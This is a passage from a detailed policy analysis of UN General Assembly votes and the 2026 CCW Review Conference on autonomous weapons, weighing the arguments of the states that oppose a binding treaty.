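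| Comprehensive approach and further exchanges | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Complete the elements with a view to negotiations | Against | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Put the subject on the 2026 agenda | Against | Against | Abstained | For | Abstained |

The United States accepted that human rights law applies and that the subject has an ethical side, but voted against the paragraphs that pointed towards negotiations or kept the Assembly involved. Russia also opposed negotiations, and it abstained on human rights law. In that morning's debate on military AI, according to UN Transcripts, Russia's delegate called it counterproductive to assert that human rights law applies to military uses of AI, and Iran's delegate said it would be premature to claim that existing law applies fully to AI. China abstained on all eleven paragraphs.

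India voted against the first resolution but voted in committee for the 2025 text as a whole. It abstained on the third operative paragraph, which suggests that it came to accept the Assembly's interest in the subject but not a commitment to negotiate.

In the full Assembly, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the whole text. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The paragraph on future negotiations passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. The 138 votes in favour are the best measure of support for negotiations in 2025, 26 fewer than the 164 for the whole text.

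A note in the UN library's catalogue entry for this General Assembly resolution lists Russia and China as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, and the note probably belongs to a different resolution. The committee's record lists neither country as a sponsor, and Russia voted against the text while China abstained. The note also cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd, and it lists Mexico and the Philippines as additional sponsors, although both sponsored the draft from the start.

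### The text of autumn 2026

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China and India did not. The same five opponents and Burundi had voted against the December 2025 text.

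A direct call for negotiations would go further than the 2025 wording, which asked states to complete the elements and mentioned negotiations only as a later aim. But "rules" need not be binding, and calling for negotiations is different from deciding to convene a treaty conference under the Assembly's own authority.

Over the four years, the United States changed its vote the most, from support in 2023 to opposition in 2025 and 2026. Its policy on a treaty changed less than its votes did, because it had already opposed a negotiating mandate in 2024. The texts it had supported were mild, and it had helped keep them that way. Israel moved from abstention in 2023 to opposition in 2025. Russia opposed the resolutions throughout.

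### Do two forums fragment the work?

India, South Africa and South Korea, among others, have worried that parallel talks in New York and Geneva could fragment the work. The concern is reasonable, because small delegations have few arms-control experts and two processes could produce two definitions of the same weapon. A government that dislikes a compromise in Geneva might also hold out for a better one in New York, or use one forum as an excuse to do nothing in the other. Belarus told the First Committee in 2025 that states should deal with military AI in existing bodies, including the expert group in Geneva. Russia welcomed the group's work in the same session, according to a United Nations transcript.

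So far the resolutions have done little to justify the worry that they would duplicate the CCW's work. The Assembly held two days of consultations in 2025, while the expert group had ten days of formal meetings. The Assembly also directed states to the CCW for the drafting and took up questions that the Geneva talks had left aside.

The 2025 votes also suggest that fragmentation is not the main objection of the states most opposed. These states did not ask for a separate vote on the paragraph that placed the subject within the CCW, but the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the next paragraph, which asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements with a view to negotiations. A government concerned only with keeping the work in one place could have supported that paragraph, since it sent the work to the CCW.

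The argument fits India and South Korea only slightly better, because both abstained on the same paragraph. India's abstention on "further exchanges" is at least consistent with a dislike of more meetings in New York. South Africa voted for all eleven paragraphs, so any concern it had about parallel forums did not stop it from supporting the Assembly's role.

Some European governments may also prefer Geneva without opposing a treaty. Fifteen NATO members sponsored the 2023 resolution, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Three sponsored the next one, and only Belgium sponsored the 2025 one. Yet in September 2025, 14 NATO members joined the statement in Geneva that the draft elements were ready for negotiations. This is weak evidence, since governments have various reasons to sponsor a text or not, but it suggests that the drop in sponsors in New York did not come from a loss of interest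 in negotiating.

The risk of fragmentation would grow if the Assembly began to negotiate a treaty while the CCW was still drafting its instrument. States would then have two texts to reconcile, and two groups of states might end up bound by different rules.

### Do large majorities matter without the main military powers?

Campaigners see the votes as the start of a norm, a shared standard that influences governments even before it becomes law. They have a point about the politics, because each vote makes it harder to claim that only a few activist states care about the subject, and the annual agenda item forces opponents to state their position in public. The votes also show how isolated the United States has become among its allies. Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom all voted for the paragraph on future negotiations.

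The prospect of action in the General Assembly may also have put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva. The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, and about two weeks later the CCW's parties adopted the first mandate that mentioned an "instrument". Reluctant states may have agreed to the mandate to keep the subject in a forum where they could block decisions. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the proposals behind the mandate had already been made.

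The resolutions add very little to the law. Assembly resolutions can serve as evidence of customary law if they show that states believe a rule binds them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that resolutions adopted with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions did not show this. Only five or six states opposed the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but they include some of the states most likely to use the weapons. The larger problem is that the resolutions contain hardly any rule for which they could be evidence. The firmest sentence in resolution 80/57 reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which every government already accepts. A norm on human control would need to state what control people must have. The Assembly has not attempted this and stressed only "the importance of the role of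 humans in the use of force".

Sceptics can also point out that the Assembly passes such resolutions easily. In December 2024 it adopted 72 disarmament texts in two meetings, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. India has for decades sponsored a resolution on a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, but there is still no such convention. The First Committee approved the resolution again in 2025, by 113 votes to 50 with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The comparison is imperfect, because the nuclear text has ten times as many opponents as the one on autonomous weapons. But it shows that a majority can repeat a demand almost indefinitely without getting it when the states that own the weapons refuse.

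The events of 2026 support the sceptics for now. In October, 163 states called for negotiations, and in November the Review Conference declined to open them. A vote in New York is also weaker evidence of a government's commitment than a position taken in Geneva. In December 2025, 138 states in the full Assembly supported the paragraph on future negotiations, but only 42 had by then declared in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate on the actual draft, a number that rose to 76 by September 2026. Part of the gap is due to the more than sixty UN members that do not belong to the CCW. Even so, the 76 are a better guide than the 163 to how many governments would enter negotiations prepared to accept obligations.

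## Why did the November 2026 Review Conference not open treaty negotiations?

The 163 states that called for negotiations in October 2026 could not start them in Geneva, where one objection could block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report, and the United States and several of its allies did not want binding rules either. Supporters of a treaty settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument because they feared they would otherwise get nothing.

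### The proposals on the table

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a sixth protocol to the CCW. Their proposal, described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), was for the expert group to meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year. The seven states wanted the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, and proposed no prohibitions of their own. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his dates and figures deserve more trust than his remarks about motives.

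On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version. It also provided for negotiations and a draft protocol, but with 15 days of meetings in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Six days later the General Assembly's First Committee approved its resolution asking the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a one-year deadline, said in advance that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources".

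The United States and Russia had earlier said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. At the conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report summarised in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, from Head Topics, a site that condenses other outlets' news, instead describes an American proposal to spread any *negotiations* over five years. NPR's version fits the earlier American position better.

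| Mandate or proposal | Task | Intended result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | A report, with the instrument's legal nature left open | 10 days a year until 2026 |
| Seven states | Negotiate | A draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Negotiate | A draft protocol | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 |
| United States, as NPR reported it | Talk | Optional guidelines | Five years |
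| Mandate of 21 November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | An instrument, and a recommendation on its legal nature | Two years |

### The week in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and stalled before noon. Russia blocked the adoption of an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, in the debate, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, ordered informal consultations and was still seeking a solution six hours later. Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support".

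Russia said it objected because of what it called the EU's irresponsible behaviour, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Either may be true, but Russia had used a similar tactic before. It delayed the 2023 annual meeting by blocking the rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally for all three days. The tactic therefore predates the seven-state proposal, although it was especially effective at the 2026 conference, which had five working days and a major decision to make.

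The delegates again met informally, which let them discuss a draft without an adopted agenda. Russia's objection therefore no longer kept them from talking, but the observers were still shut out. The conference also failed to do its regular review of how states apply the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this disappointed her, according to Anews.

On Thursday, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics. The site prematurely declared the talks a failure in a headline on Friday. Delegates continued past the scheduled end of the conference, and negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

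Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, four of the seven sponsors, softened their positions in the final hours. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving empty-handed. The fear was realistic, because the expert group's 2023 mandate ran only until this conference and the parties needed consensus to renew it. Without agreement, the group would have had no instructions for 2027. That would have harmed a government opposed to new rules very little, while the sponsors would have lost the only forum in which the main military powers were discussing a text with them. The sponsors could still have taken the subject to another forum, as a later section discusses.

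### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

The central words of the decision are "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The instrument is to address autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. The expert group is to report in 2028 and can also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

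The press accounts seem to conflict on this last point. Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to Stanciuc, whereas Løvold puts the words "binding protocol" in quotation marks. The most likely explanation is that the decision names a binding protocol as something the group may recommend, but not as the aim of its work.

In diplomacy, "negotiate" usually means to bargain over a text that governments intend to conclude as an agreement, while "elaborate" means to work out a text in detail, leaving open what governments will do with it. Past mandates have not followed this distinction consistently. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty in December 2024. In the CCW, the parties agreed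 in 2002 to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, without deciding whether it would be binding, and it became Protocol V a year later. In 2007 they also agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but those talks failed in 2011.

A mandate to "elaborate" can produce a treaty, and the word "negotiate" does not guarantee one. The cybercrime mandate was clear because it used the word "convention". The November 2026 mandate does not include "negotiate", the verb supporters wanted, or a noun that makes clear whether the result should be a treaty. By refusing "negotiate", Russia mainly gained an argument it can use later. If other states present a draft protocol in 2028, Russia can say that it never agreed to negotiate one.

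The words "by consensus" probably matter more than the verb, because a binding protocol now needs consensus at three points. The experts have to agree on the text, then agree to recommend making it binding, and the parties have to adopt the protocol at a later meeting. Any state can accept the text and still object to making it binding.

### What changed from the 2023 mandate

The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in December 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the GGE on LAWS, and they kept the verb in 2022. Its object has changed, from measures in 2021, which could have been almost anything, to a set of elements in 2023. The group now has to produce an entire instrument, with whatever opening provisions, definitions and final clauses that requires.

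The new mandate also allows the experts to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Under the 2023 mandate, they were not to prejudge the nature of the instrument, so they could put off that question. A government that wants a treaty can now put it on the agenda without exceeding the mandate. This helps treaty supporters, although it does not give them more votes.

The reference to humanitarian law appears to be new too, and it may favour the other side. According to Yeni Şafak, Thöni told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. This is a version of the two-tier approach based on existing law, as the United States and its partners proposed in 2023. Opponents of a ban on all weapons that target people could argue that it goes beyond the mandate, because some attacks on enemy soldiers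 with such weapons might be lawful today. Supporters could reply that the CCW exists to add rules to existing law, and that its ban on blinding lasers did so.

### Who blocked negotiations?

The evidence is strongest against Russia. It blocked the agenda on the first day in front of the other delegations, and Løvold identifies it as the state that refused to accept the word "negotiate". Thöni said only that some delegations had objected to the word. Advocacy groups blamed obstruction "largely" on Russia, and activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

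The evidence against the United States is less direct. Løvold names both countries in his headline but only Russia in his account of how the word "negotiate" was dropped. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that the United States opposed a binding agreement, and the American proposal of five years of talks on guidelines is consistent with that. The United States had also voted against the October resolution. But once Russia had refused, the United States did not need to object formally, so nobody can say for certain whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate alone. Its proposal suggests that it would at least have resisted one.

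In the longest list reported, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States, according to Stanciuc. The diplomats were anonymous and represented one side of the argument, but their list fits these governments' earlier actions. Britain, Japan and South Korea sponsored the draft articles of 2023 with the United States, without committing themselves to a treaty. Turkey said in September 2026 that it did not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument, and Israel voted against the October resolution.

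China, Iran and Ukraine are not on the diplomats' list. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The coverage mentions Ukraine mainly as a place where armies have tested or used such weapons.

NATO members had no common position. Belgium co-sponsored the proposal to negotiate, and Norway had called in October for a strong negotiating mandate with prohibitions and regulations. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey resisted any binding rules. In September 2025, France and Germany had both joined the statement that the draft elements were ready for negotiations. A government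 can want to negotiate without wanting every part of the result to be binding, so their positions were not necessarily contradictory. But the 76 states that supported this statement a year later were less united about the outcome than about starting negotiations.

Public opinion does not explain the British position. Løvold reports that in a survey published in October, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

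### Achievement or missed opportunity?

News agencies interpreted the result in opposite ways. The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". AFP's story, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the same decision as a first step towards an agreement.

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted for 2026, but stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Thöni emphasized that the parties had agreed, after more than ten years of discussion, to start work on an international instrument. As president of the conference, he had an interest in its success, but his description of the mandate is accurate.

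Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were putting off the problem for two more years. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised the agreement for failing to set out the steps to adopt new rules. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and regretted that it had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

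Officials and campaigners disagree more about what to compare the new mandate with than about the facts. The officials are right that the talks advanced, because the mandate goes further than the 2023 one. But it also falls well short of both October drafts, which would have required a protocol, as the campaigners say. The expert group now has to draft an instrument, so Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute exaggerated when he said that states had decided it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue".

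"Watered-down" is a fair description of what happened to Schialer's draft, but the opponents did not get everything they wanted either. In mid-October Løvold predicted that the United States and Russia would seek a mandate built around voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and an extension with no firm deadline. They kept the veto, but the parties did not limit the work to voluntary measures, and they set a date in 2028, three years earlier than the American proposal would have allowed.

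### Are the talks still stalled?

The talks were still stalled on whether the rules should be binding. The parties had not chosen among the four options the experts listed in 2018, and had given themselves until 2028 to receive a recommendation.

The word "stalled" describes the drafting less accurately. Since 2013, the mandates for the talks have advanced slowly but continuously from discussing questions to drafting a whole instrument, and Russia and the United States consented to each step.

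The expert group may still run short of time. It had 30 days of formal meetings to produce the September elements. If the parties keep to ten days a year, it will have 20 days to produce a complete instrument and a recommendation on its legal nature. The seven sponsors wanted more days than that for 2027 alone. Nakamitsu urged governments to start work as early as the Monday after the conference.

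The first drafts should show whether the group is moving toward a treaty or toward guidelines. In September the chair dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, partly because some delegations considered "shall" treaty language. If those delegations accept "shall" in a 2027 draft, the group will in effect be writing a treaty, even though its mandate does not use the word "negotiate". If they insist on "should", it will be writing something close to the guidelines that the United States proposed.

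## What reasons do the opposing states give, and do they hold?

The governments that resisted a treaty in November 2026 differ in what they object to. Russia sees no need for any new rule. The United States would accept written guidelines but not a treaty. Singapore would welcome a binding treaty one day if the states that build the weapons joined it. These differences matter because an argument that justifies postponing a treaty may not justify refusing guidelines.

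These governments mostly make six arguments. Many of their recent statements date from 7 and 8 September 2026, when delegates prepared for the Review Conference a few days after the expert group adopted its elements. Quotations from those two days come from automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Some are interpreters' words rather than the delegates' own, so the wording is approximate.

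### Existing law is enough

On 8 September the Russian delegate said that international law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Konstantin Vorontsov, of the Russian foreign ministry, told the conference in November that the existing rules need no modernising or adapting, according to *Машинальный ответ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States also argues that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report that Al-Monitor (2026) carried in March.

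The argument has two premises. Every party accepts the first, that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The second is that the law's general duties are clear enough for commanders and engineers to know what to do. If both are true, a new rule would either repeat those duties or forbid attacks that are lawful today.

The second premise is doubtful. In traffic law, a general duty to drive with care already covers someone who passes a school at 90 kilometres an hour, but countries still set a speed limit there so that drivers don't have to guess what care requires and the police can check their speed.

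The CCW's parties did the same for landmines. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to mines, but the 1996 amended protocol added numerical standards. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines from a distance, or lays them outside marked and guarded areas, at least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An engineer can build and test a fuse to that standard, but nobody could derive those figures from the word "indiscriminate". Russia and the United States both joined the amended protocol.

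A maximum search time would help in a similar way with the munition that hunts radar trucks. Under the general duties, whether 40 minutes is acceptable depends on what the officer could reasonably expect to happen on the farmland, and an investigator would have to reconstruct what she knew. If a treaty set a limit of, for example, one hour, the investigator could settle the matter by checking the munition's log. The manufacturer would also know years in advance that the weapon needs a timer.

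Specific rules can also forbid more than general duties do. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, even if the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The United States joined that protocol in 2009 but reserved the right to make such attacks where it judged that incendiaries would cause fewer casualties than other weapons. As the reservation suggests, a rule simple enough to check will sometimes forbid the less harmful choice.

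Austria's delegate argued on 8 September that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". The ICRC said that the September report mostly restates general principles and lacks the operational guidance that people who develop and use the weapons need. The American delegation partly agreed, saying that the experts had not had time to resolve how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons or when a modified system needs a new review. If government lawyers need several more years to work out what the law requires, it is unlikely to be clear to an officer about to launch a munition.

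Russia makes the same argument about other weapons. On 8 September it also said existing law was sufficient for explosive weapons in populated areas and no new norms were needed. The day before, according to the United Nations transcript, it said the solution to problems with conventional weapons lies "purely in full compliance" with existing provisions. Applied consistently, this position would have ruled out the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Russia joined. Because the argument applies equally to every new rule, it does little to show whether autonomous weapons in particular need one.

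The opposing states are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. This matters because nobody can excuse an unlawful attack by pointing to the lack of a treaty. But it doesn't mean that a specific rule would add nothing. Their argument is still a useful warning for drafters, because a commander could be tempted to treat anything a list of required limits leaves out as permitted.

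### Autonomy makes attacks more precise

Russia said on 8 September that it already sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, which can reduce the harm from their use. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that the United States and Israel also think new technology can make weapons more accurate. The United States made the case most fully in a 2018 paper for the expert group. It argued that automated functions could help a force notice civilians, identify targets and estimate the effects of an attack. It said they could also give soldiers less reason to shoot at once in self-defence, because a machine can be exposed to risks that a frightened person would not accept.

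Human control does not guarantee accuracy. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people had watched a car for hours and misread what they saw. If a machine made fewer such mistakes, a rule that keeps people in charge of each decision could lead to more deaths.

But "precise" can mean either that a weapon lands where someone aimed it or that it chooses the right target. Guided weapons have become far better at landing where they are aimed, while the argument for autonomy depends on their choosing the right target.

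The best evidence would compare how often autonomous weapons and human crews misidentify targets under the same battlefield conditions. Russia gave no figures with its claim, and the critics' evidence is not much more exact. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the American broadcaster NPR that such systems do not understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". She did not give a rate. Sources also disagree about whether such weapons have been used. The same article cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons, but activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times.

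Two public cases show how poorly a result from one setting can predict performance in another, though neither gives a general error rate. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. It performed well on images like those in its training data. On images taken from a different angle, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although it reported about 90 per cent confidence. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a hostile missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

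Even a good error rate would not settle the matter, because the share of correct attacks also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition's software recognises 95 per cent of radar trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary lorries for them. If it inspects every vehicle, the share of its matches that are really radars is:

*(radars × 0.95) ÷ (radars × 0.95 + lorries × 0.01)*

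With three radars and ten lorries in the square, about 97 per cent of the matches are correct. With three radars and 300 lorries, the same software is correct about 49 per cent of the time. To get back above 90 per cent, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a tenth of its original level. The officer could achieve more by sending the munition somewhere with less traffic. The precision argument therefore supports limiting where these weapons operate, which most of the proposed rules would do.

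The number of attacks matters as well. If a weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack but is so cheap and quick that an army attacks three times as often, the total number of mistakes rises by half.

The claim that autonomous weapons are more precise is plausible for narrow classes of target, such as radars and incoming missiles, but unproven in general. It is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons but a weak one against the two-tier approach, which would let states keep precise systems and require them to test them. A government that trusts the accuracy of its weapons would have little reason to object to testing. Brazil regretted on 8 September that the final elements no longer mention reliability or predictability.

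### Each state should choose its own form of control

Russia accepts that human control matters. Its delegate called it an important element in ensuring that armies obey the law, and in November Vorontsov listed it among the subjects for further work. But on 8 September Russia also said that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. The United States largely prefers to let individual states impose controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

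The reasoning has some merit. Most accounts of human control accept that suitable control varies with the weapon and the setting, and armies differ in their command structures and training. A treaty that required a radio link would be useless for a weapon that operates under water, where radio barely works.

The Russian proposal would let a state choose a form of control too weak to ensure compliance. Russia itself values control because it makes compliance possible, so someone has to be able to say when a chosen method fails to do that. Under the proposal, only the state using the weapon could. People in the path of an attack would therefore depend on the attacker's standard, whatever their own government had decided. The Philippine delegate made a related point on 8 September, saying that autonomous weapons concern everybody and that the great military powers should not be the main ones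 to discuss them.

A treaty can require a result without prescribing the method. The mine protocol, for example, sets failure rates but lets each manufacturer design the fuse. A rule for the radar munition could similarly require its search to end at a time the commander has set, even if the radio link fails. Armies might meet that requirement with a timer, a small battery, or a recall signal with automatic self-destruction as a backup.

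RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text in Geneva and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. If this is accurate, the two governments rejected a specific minimum requirement as well as detailed instructions on how to meet it. Their argument supports letting states choose their own methods, but it does not justify having no common minimum.

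### The technology is too unsettled

On the conference's opening day, the Russian foreign ministry called additional limits and bans on autonomous weapons premature, according to the state outlet RT. Kozyulin, who does not speak for the government, told Kommersant that Russia objects to setting new prohibitions too early and fears that rules aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already own. He said states should agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for a treaty. He cited the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty as a warning because he thinks governments adopted it hastily under public pressure and it changed little in practice.

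Until September 2026, the strongest part of this argument was the lack of an agreed definition, because states cannot comply with a rule about weapons they cannot identify. The expert group has since agreed on a characterization, which the United States praised. The US delegate said on 8 September that agreement had "long eluded us", partly because the technology moves so fast, and that the new text describes "in a flexible and clear way" what is distinctive about these weapons. The text defines them by what they do, so it applies equally to simple pattern-matchers and neural networks, and new kinds of software don't make it obsolete. Some borderline cases remain, but a government that accepted the characterization can no longer easily argue that states don't know what they would be regulating.

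The comparison with the Arms Trade Treaty is also weak. The General Assembly started work on that treaty in 2006, more than six years before adopting it. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, so a protocol in 2027 would have followed thirteen years of meetings.

Harder questions remain. On 8 September France listed several that need more work by the experts, including reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and testing methods. The United States proposed a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, and subgroups for particular legal or technical problems. These suggestions are sensible, but states can follow them while they negotiate. Norway pointed out that the CCW's talks on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s combined negotiations with meetings of specialists. The ICRC said that governments should resolve the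 open issues in negotiations instead of using them as a reason for delay.

Waiting also carries risks. The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and institutions depend on it. Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the expert group, warned in March that delay would leave states "overtaken by technological developments", Al-Monitor reported. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International wants negotiations before the weapons become "entrenched in military practice", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On Collingridge's account, both sides are partly right, and the usual compromise is a treaty that states can amend and regularly review.

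It is harder to say how much time the work needs. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American proposal of five years and said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The mine-ban treaty of 1997 took about 14 months, but its supporters negotiated without a consensus rule. The CCW has such a rule, so that pace would require goodwill from Russia and the United States, which has little to do with how mature the technology is.

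### Rules would stigmatise civilian technology

India is concerned about the side effects of regulation. On 8 September its ambassador said that any future framework should not "impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use" of emerging technologies, and that states should avoid stigmatising them.

The premise is that weapons and civilian products share components. The software that lets a munition recognise a truck resembles the software that lets a car avoid one, and the cameras and chips may be identical. If a treaty made "autonomy" sound illegitimate, banks might hesitate to lend to a robotics company, or a supplier country might refuse to export the chips. Such refusals would hurt a developing country more than one that makes everything itself. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation that spoke as an observer, wants stricter rules on autonomous weapons but voiced a similar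 worry. It asked for technology transfers to developing countries so that nobody gains a monopoly.

States have banned weapons before without banning civilian uses of the same technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals based on why they are made or kept, and it explicitly protects peaceful chemistry. After the CCW banned blinding lasers, surgeons and surveyors kept using other kinds of lasers, and soldiers kept using laser rangefinders. The September 2026 elements pose even less of a threat to civilian industry, because they describe a complete weapon system that engages targets and no longer include the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

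India's concern would apply again to that paragraph. If negotiators restore a ban on transferring unlawful systems, they will have to decide whether it covers components, and a careless decision could hurt civilian buyers. India's argument is therefore a reasonable condition on the drafting. India hardly uses it to reject an instrument, since its ambassador spoke the same day of "discussions on a specific instrument" and asked only that everyone's concerns be taken into account.

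### A treaty without the main military powers would not work

Singapore put this argument most clearly. Its delegate said on 8 September that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to develop and operate these weapons stayed outside it. The delegate said Singapore shares the hope for binding rules and that many would regard a legally binding instrument as the "gold standard", but a premature treaty would not meet that standard. South Korea also stressed the need to bring "all major states into the process", and Japan values the CCW because the major players take part in it.

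This is the strongest of the six arguments, because its factual premise is so plausible. A rule on autonomous weapons is meant to change what happens in attacks, and it will change less if most of the attackers have not accepted it. A small state that gave up such weapons while larger neighbours kept them might also be less safe.

However, this argument is a weak reason not to negotiate inside the CCW. The main military powers already take part in those talks, and the consensus rule would have let them block any treaty that came out of an early mandate to negotiate. The argument applies more to a treaty that willing states might make elsewhere, which a later section examines.

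Whether it is reasonable to object that a treaty without the United States would have gaps also depends on which state is objecting. Singapore can fairly raise the point, but the United States cannot use it as a reason to stay out, because its own absence would create the gap.

Singapore's conduct suggests that its test of effectiveness is too strict. Like the United States, Russia and China, it has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Yet its delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025 that Singapore has had indefinite moratoriums on exporting mines since 1998 and cluster munitions since 2008 (*First Committee, 15th plenary meeting*, 2025). Both moratoriums began when the treaties were new. Singapore may have had other reasons for them, but the timing suggests that a treaty without the main powers can influence some governments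 that do not join it.

### What each government opposes

The arguments support different degrees of resistance. A state that thinks existing law is enough has a reason to oppose any new rule, while one that wants each state to choose its own controls can accept guidelines but will dislike a binding text. Doubts about the technology and about which states would join a treaty are reasons to wait. The table shows where eight governments fall on this scale.

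| State | Recent statement or action | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8 September 2026: sees no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions | Any new rule |
| United States | 8 September 2026: wants to clarify "what specific measures states should implement"; November: proposes optional guidelines | Binding form |
| Israel | 8 September 2026: stresses that the agreed outcome does not prejudge the legal nature of the elements | Binding form |
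| United Kingdom | 8 September 2026: wants a mandate that "can command broad support" | Binding form, according to press reports |
| South Korea | 8 September 2026: wants all major states in the process | Binding form, at least for now |
| Japan | 8 September 2026: wants "rules that can command consensus" | Binding form, at least for now |
| India | 8 September 2026: wants "sufficient time" for the group to continue deliberating | Binding form now |
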